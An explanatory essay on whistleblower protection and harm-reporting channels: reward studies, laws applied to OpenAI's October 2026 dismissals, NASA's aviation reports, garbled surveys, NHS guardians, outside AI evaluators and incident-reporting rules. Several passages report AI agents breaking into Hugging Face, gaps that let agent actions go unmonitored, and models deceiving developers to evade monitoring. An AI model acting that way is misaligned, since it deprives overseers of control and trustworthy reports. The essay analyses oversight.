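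Rewards give employees something to gain by reporting fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41 per cent of the cases, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

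The gap between health care and other industries might have causes besides money, such as how easily a nurse or billing clerk can see a false claim. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, gives firmer evidence on the effect of money. They compared fraud cases under federal courts whose rulings made rewards more or less attractive. Stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits, longer government investigations, and a larger share of cases that the government joined or that settled. This suggests that the money did not mainly attract worthless claims, which should have lowered the share of successful cases.

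Whistleblower rewards like these would be hard to copy for AI safety because they come out of recovered money or fines. Dodd-Frank pays 10 to 30 per cent of penalties above $1 million. SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation, so a 30 per cent reward would be at most $300,000 per violation. By comparison, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. A reward programme for AI staff would need much larger fines or public money.

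### Applying the laws to the October 2026 dismissals

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang say OpenAI dismissed them because they raised safety concerns or worked with outside researchers. OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. Under most of the laws, their claims would fail on an early question, whichever account is true.

| Law | What the researchers would first have to show |
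|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | That the act covers OpenAI, whose shares do not trade publicly, and that they had reported fraud or a breach of securities rules |
| Dodd-Frank | That they had reported a possible securities violation to the SEC before OpenAI dismissed them |
| EU directive | That an EU country's law covered their jobs, and that they had reported a breach of the AI Act or another listed law |
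| New York Labor Law | That they worked in New York, and that they had reported lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if it had been in force | That they had reported a breach of federal law, a security lapse, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

California law is the most promising for the three researchers if they worked in the state. Each would have to be a covered employee under SB 53. All three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions, and two helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The act's list of critical safety incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk. Korbak's work on monitoring seems closely related to that kind of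 incident. The other two would need to show that their duties included managing such risks.

Each would then have to identify a protected report. Korbak would need to show reasonable cause to believe that the loss of monitoring he had warned about posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. He might do this by naming a model and explaining how it could escape control. A general worry about the direction of research might not be specific enough. If OpenAI had promised monitoring or outside assessment in its published safety framework, and he reasonably believed the company was not providing it, he could instead argue that OpenAI was breaching the framework.

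Korbak's complaints to his managers would count as protected reports, and Balesni's conversation with a senior executive probably would too. Their messages to METR and to Ryan Greenblatt would not, because neither recipient is an authority on the act's list. Permission to talk to Greenblatt would help Balesni rebut the charge of misconduct, but it would not make the conversation a protected report. The letter of 8 October came after the dismissals, so it cannot have caused them. Wang would have to point to a report of her own, because the others' complaints would not automatically protect her.

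If the researchers got that far, they would need to show that a protected report had contributed to the decision. The timing of the decision would help a little. Emails in which managers complained about the researchers' warnings would help much more, as would evidence that colleagues who had used the same channels kept their jobs. Korbak has described the lack of a written explanation. This does not prove retaliation, but a judge might wonder why a company with a strong case had not put it in writing.

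OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed each researcher even if they had never raised a concern. It would also have to tell the court what the breach of trust it has alleged was. Proof that one researcher had leaked a valuable secret might be enough in that person's case, even if managers had also resented the warnings, but it would not decide the other two cases.

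## Designing reports and channels that bring harm to light

Even a strong whistleblower law usually helps an employee only after her employer has punished her. She would be safer if she could report a danger without her employer learning who she was, or if an outsider could find the danger without her help. American aviation has had a confidential reporting channel for 50 years.

### Pilots' reports to NASA

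On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA then invited pilots to report such mistakes, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the collection of reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots. The FAA still pays for the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

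Suppose a first officer mishears an instruction and climbs to 11,000 feet instead of 10,000. She describes the mistake on NASA's form and writes her name and telephone number on a separate identification strip. At least two analysts read the report, from a staff that includes many retired pilots and controllers. If it reveals an urgent hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming her. An analyst may phone her with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it to her without keeping a copy. It also removes or makes less specific anything else that could identify her, deleting the airline's name and replacing "14:10 on 6 October" with the month and a six-hour period. The rest of the report may go into a public database, and NASA publishes instructive cases in a monthly newsletter.

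The stamped strip is the pilot's proof that she reported. If she sent the report within ten days, the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence for the mistake, although it may still record a violation. This limited immunity does not cover crimes, accidents, mistakes that show a pilot is not competent to fly, or deliberate violations such as flying low over a friend's house for fun. It also does not cover anyone whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

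NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Charles Billings and Ed Cheaney analysed the first 28,000 reports and found in 1981 that more than 70 per cent involved a problem in passing information from one person to another. Accident investigations alone would have taken much longer to show that pattern. Nobody can say how many accidents the system has prevented, because training, radar and cockpit warnings also improved over the same decades.

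The number of reports can't serve as an accident rate. The system does not collect accident reports, and nobody knows what share of other mistakes pilots report. Two pilots and a controller may all describe the same event. The immunity also affects the count. For example, pilots might make 5,000 altitude errors a year and report 500 of them. If the FAA then installs software that detects such errors automatically, many more pilots will want the stamped strip, and reports might rise to 1,500 although nobody is flying any worse. NASA warns against using the database to estimate how common a problem is. Even after analysts match duplicate reports, the count is at best a minimum for the number of events.

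The immunity binds only the FAA, so an airline that recognises the flight from the description may still discipline the pilot. Removing names also protects reporters much less in a small workplace. If someone reports that a particular training run at an AI company had no monitoring, the description alone may narrow the possible reporters to six people.

### Surveys that protect the person who answers

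A survey can protect people by making each answer unreliable while keeping the total accurate. Suppose factory workers report by phone whether a supervisor has hit them. With hard garbling, a computer changes a random share of the "no" answers to "yes" before anyone sees them and leaves every real "yes" unchanged. The workers know this in advance. If a supervisor gets hold of the records and finds a "yes" beside a worker's name, she can say the computer put it there, and he can't prove otherwise.

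The researchers know the garbling chance, so they can remove its effect from the total. If p is the true share of workers who would answer "yes" and g is the chance that a "no" becomes a "yes", then

recorded share = p + (1 − p)g

p = (recorded share − g) ÷ (1 − g)

If the true share of "yes" answers is 10 per cent and each "no" has a 20 per cent chance of being recorded as "yes", the recorded share is 10% + 90% × 20% = 28 per cent. The true share can be recovered by calculating (28% − 20%) ÷ 80% = 10 per cent. Only 10 of every 28 recorded "yes" answers are real, so any given recorded "yes" is more likely to be false than true.

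An older technique, randomised response, asks people to toss a coin in private and say "yes" if it lands on heads, whatever the truth. But people with nothing to report often refuse to give a false "yes", which makes the remaining "yes" answers incriminating again. Hard garbling avoids this because the computer changes some "no" answers to "yes" itself.

Even when records are protected, an organisation's response to a complaint can reveal who made it. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel studied a manager who threatens to punish a worker if an inspector turns up. If inspectors visit every team with a complaint and no others, the worker can avoid punishment entirely by staying silent. If they instead visit 70 per cent of teams with a complaint and 30 per cent of those without one, complaining raises her risk by 40 percentage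 points instead of 100. The manager must also punish silent workers 30 per cent of the time to keep his threat credible. This makes intimidation less effective and harder for him to sustain. The drawback is that inspectors ignore some real complaints and waste time on some well-run teams.

The theory gives another reason to distrust a low number of complaints, which may mean that threats are deterring people from complaining. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest varying how strongly inspectors respond to complaints and checking whether the number of complaints changes.

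Laura Boudreau, Chassang and two colleagues tested hard garbling with a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh for *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023). They randomly assigned workers to different versions of a phone survey about their supervisors, with some answering directly and others with hard garbling. The last column below shows the direct-question shares raised by the reported increases, and excludes the false "yes" answers.

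| Behaviour reported | Direct question | Increase with hard garbling | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% | about 14% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | about 7% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | about 6% |

A manufacturer that relied on the direct questions would have missed about three-quarters of the physical harassment that workers were willing to report under better protection. The true share may be higher, because some workers may not have trusted the garbling. The researchers also tried spending more time building rapport and not asking workers which team they were on, and both seemed to increase reporting.

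The study found that the harassment was not limited to a few managers, and that victims were often the only ones on their team. This is a problem for employers who wait for a second complaint before acting, because in many teams there will never be one.

Hard garbling makes estimates less precise. In a survey of 1,000 people with a true share of 10 per cent, honest direct answers would give a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. Garbling at 20 per cent raises it to about 3.5 points, and the employer would need to survey three and a half times as many people to restore the precision. In a team of ten with one recorded "yes", the formula gives an impossible share of −12.5 per cent. Hard garbling is therefore useful for finding out whether a factory has a problem, but it can't justify disciplining a particular supervisor, which requires a complaint that an investigator can follow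 up.

### Guardians in English hospitals

In 2015 Robert Francis, who had led the Stafford inquiries, recommended in his review *Freedom to Speak Up* that every NHS trust have a person to whom staff could take a concern. The NHS then required trusts to appoint one, called a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian. The guardian is usually an employee of the trust who works outside the ordinary line of management. A nurse can tell the guardian about a dangerous ward, and the guardian takes the concern to someone with the power to act, keeps her name confidential if she wishes, and tells her what happened. Guardians also report to the board. They don't normally investigate concerns themselves and can't order a manager to do anything.

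Staff brought about 7,000 cases to Guardians in 2017/18 and more than 32,000 in 2023/24, according to the National Guardian's Office, which trains and supports the Guardians. Roughly a fifth of the 2023/24 cases concerned patient safety or the quality of care, and a larger share concerned colleagues' behaviour. In about one case in 25, the person said they had suffered for speaking up.

As with Boeing's Speak Up submissions, the rise alone doesn't show that staff trust the system more. But in the NHS staff survey, the share of staff who were confident that their trust would deal with unsafe care fell between 2021 and 2025. Guardians may have made it easier to raise a concern without making managers any more likely to act on it. The survey can't show what would have happened without guardians, because every trust had one.

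Aled Jones and colleagues interviewed 87 guardians for a study published in 2022 and found that trusts gave them very different amounts of time and support. A guardian with one day a week can take calls but has little time to notice that five calls from different wards describe the same faulty pump. Guardians also depend on the executives they may have to challenge.

In July 2025 Penny Dash's government-commissioned review of patient-safety bodies recommended closing the National Guardian's Office as a separate organisation. The government accepted this, but trusts keep their guardians. The case for the change is that the NHS had too many bodies with overlapping duties. But a guardian in a dispute with her chief executive loses an independent national office that could take her side.

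### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An outsider with free access to an organisation can find problems without waiting for an employee to come forward. AI developers have used outside evaluators for years, though mostly on restrictive terms. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

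That summer METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. The public therefore could not tell whether a subject was missing because the evaluators had found nothing or because OpenAI had removed it. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

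In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give evaluators access on much better terms. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A separate, agreed subject for each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish after OpenAI has removed confidential information |
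| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Delay | METR had asked developers for timely publication | OpenAI may request a delay |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information much as they would with a colleague | Apollo needs OpenAI's involvement to speak to staff who are not pre-approved |

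#### Scope and access

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic also has two lower tiers. The lowest is for narrow investigations, and evaluators in it need Anthropic's approval to publish. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier.

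Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing some safety evidence would help malicious users or competitors. It proposes that evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions instead. It says they need expertise and independence, which includes owning no shares in the company.

OpenAI's four agreements are narrower. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

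- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. A broader study of monitoring depends on further agreement.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
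- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These projects are useful, and several concern weaknesses that the Hugging Face attack exposed. But thezvi points out that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An assessor whose contract covers one training run is also unlikely to come across a problem in another. If staff at a company broke a promise about testing, evaluators would be more likely to find out under the Anthropic arrangement.

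OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the company also sees the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. The agreements may meet those commitments, but Sam Altman had promised more than the accord required. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed the previous month, called Altman's September promise of "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise".

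#### Whether staff can speak freely

Anthropic staff may share information with METR's team "as they would with a colleague" working on alignment risk, except on off-limits subjects, according to the company's statement in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). For example, an engineer worried about a test can mention it informally to an evaluator.

An OpenAI engineer who is not on Apollo's approved list can approach Apollo's assessors, but they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets assessors ask to speak to people who are not on the list. This helps assessors who already know whom to ask for, but does little for an engineer who wants to raise a concern without her managers finding out. The dismissals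 in October gave her more reason to worry.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, thought only two of the four assessors could talk to employees. OpenAI's announcement describes discussions with its researchers more generally, so the two accounts may differ over which employees assessors can talk to and for what purpose. Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Those messages would help an assessor spot a worry that nobody had thought to mention in an interview.

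Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That right matters because readers could learn from repeated refusals. Some restriction on publishing is still reasonable, since a mistaken or malicious remark could do real damage if an assessor published it unchecked.

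#### What redaction does to a report

METR's work on another project at Anthropic shows how much redaction can remove. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this project was separate from the new arrangement for embedded evaluators.

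In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. But METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

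Despite the redactions, METR criticised the company, saying that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An investor or regulator who had read only the company's report would not have learned of METR's objections.

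Because METR could disclose that material had been redacted, outsiders knew to ask about it. On 27 November a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the missing material. Pip White, who runs the company's British and Irish business, declined to provide it. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne (2026) argued that a good reason for not publishing something does not justify withholding it from a committee that scrutinises the industry.

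Byrne's argument is strong because a confidential copy would let someone other than the company and its chosen evaluator check the conclusions. Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks, but it could let members read the report in a supervised room instead of giving them a copy. Redaction isn't always excessive, though. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and judged the redactions justified on balance.

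Outside review can also change what a company publishes. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of another Anthropic risk report and said it expected the company to revise the public version along the lines the two had discussed. Readers who see only the final version may not realise how much the evaluators contributed.

The evaluators' independence still has limits. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it the access and computing credits it needs for its research. The companies also choose who evaluates them, which worried David Krueger in the case of the Hugging Face review.

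### Laws that require developers to report

A company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it wants. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a system for reporting harm that AI causes once it is in use, alongside whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. They argued that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, and that existing regulators could act on some of the problems revealed by reports of harm. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act now both require developers to report certain incidents.

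| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents and possible remedies |
| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | Within 15 days of discovery | Without undue delay |
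| Confidentiality | Reports are exempt from the state's public records law | Authorities must protect trade secrets |

If an incident in California poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies. For example, the public may learn that developers reported eight incidents but not that seven came from one developer.

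The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer that has signed it should make a first report within 2 days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within 10 days for a death, and within 15 days for other serious harm. Follow-up reports come later, so the developer does not need to understand the whole incident before first reporting it.

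The definitions matter even more than the deadlines. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The act also lists deceiving the developer to escape monitoring, but excludes cases that occur in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone, so the attack may not have qualified. It fits more easily under the EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. According to ITPro, when California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, he said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Even if he is right about the number, the count of critical safety incidents under the state's own law could be close to zero.

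A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident may also discourage it from looking for incidents, since a company that monitors less will have less to report. A regulator can reduce that incentive by asking how much activity the company monitors.

Both regimes also cover models that companies use internally. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU code asks developers to describe how they use each model. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither regime specifies what information about these models a developer should disclose. A company could meet the requirement with a few general paragraphs.

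Charnock and colleagues propose asking developers questions that are harder to answer vaguely, such as how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if a model can fool its monitors. Developers could publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. This would make reports easier to compare, although a company could still count a quick glance at a change as an expert review.

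The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is examining what AI companies have told customers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios then reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from staff at other AI companies. The FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. A claim is deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions.

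This lets the agency compare a company's public assurances with its internal incident records, even if nobody has been injured. If a developer advertised that it monitored all its agents when it knew that some ran unmonitored, the FTC could act on the false claim itself. The subpoenas don't show that either company has made such a claim. A company that fears these cases may say less about safety, which is one reason for laws that also require companies to publish certain information.

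### A one-page report for a board

Directors can use much of this without a new law. The page below covers three months at an invented hospital. The first part gives the harms staff reported, split by type of ward, with 95 per cent intervals for the rates.

| Wards | Reported harms | Patient-days | Harms per 1,000 patient-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 42 | 14,000 | 3.0 (2.2–4.1) |
| Surgery | 18 | 12,000 | 1.5 (0.9–2.4) |
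| Maternity | 3 | 4,000 | 0.8 (0.2–2.2) |
| Other | 12 | 10,000 | 1.2 (0.6–2.1) |
| Total | 75 | 40,000 | 1.9 (1.5–2.4) |

The rest of the page is mostly words.

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unreported harm | Outside reviewers found 30 harms in a random sample of records. Staff had reported 12 of them (40%). The true total for the quarter is probably about 190, but could be anywhere from 130 to 330. |
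| Severe cases | A woman of 81 fell on her way to the toilet at 3 a.m. Two nurses were looking after 28 patients. She broke her hip and died nine days later. |
| | A man of 54 received ten times the intended dose of insulin after a doctor misread a handwritten chart. He recovered after two days in intensive care. |
| Not measured | Harm that appears after patients go home; harm in outpatient clinics; distress in patients who cannot speak for themselves. |
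| Concerns from staff | 16 raised: 9 upheld, 3 overruled, 4 still open. |
| Overruled: close four beds on Ward 6 at night | The medical director refused because patients would wait longer in A&E, and added one nurse instead. The nurse who raised the concern still disagrees. |
| Overruled: replace the infusion pumps | Engineers tested 20 pumps and found no fault. |
| Overruled: suspend a surgeon | An outside surgeon reviewed 40 operations and found no unusual pattern of harm. |
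| Time to closure | Median of 24 days for the 12 closed concerns. The open ones have waited 15, 31, 60 and 142 days. |

A director who reads this page can see that older patients suffer the highest rate of reported harm, that most harm goes unreported, and that night staffing came up in both a death and an overruled concern. The total of 1.9 would not have shown her any of this. She might reasonably ask first why the medical director is confident that one extra nurse is enough, and then why a concern has been held up for 142 days.

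Managers could manipulate almost every line of the report. If they merged the surgical wards with those for older people, the worst rate would fall from 3.0 to 2.3 without any change in care, so the board should set the groups in advance. Managers could also describe only the severe cases that make the hospital look unlucky. A rule that the report must include every death and permanent injury from care would prevent this, though in a bad quarter the report would run to a second page.

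The figures on concerns are even easier to manipulate. A manager can label a concern a "query" so that it is never counted, or uphold several trivial ones to improve the ratio. A manager can also close a difficult concern on day 20 with a promise to act, and then do nothing. The guardian could keep the list instead of the manager, and each concern could stay open until the person who raised it has had a chance to say whether anything changed. The board could also pick two concerns at random each quarter and hear directly from the people who raised them, if they are willing.

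The entry on what the hospital does not measure is the hardest to check, because managers can list harmless gaps and leave out the embarrassing one. An outside reviewer or the guardian is more likely to know what is missing, and should write the entry without needing the chief executive's approval.
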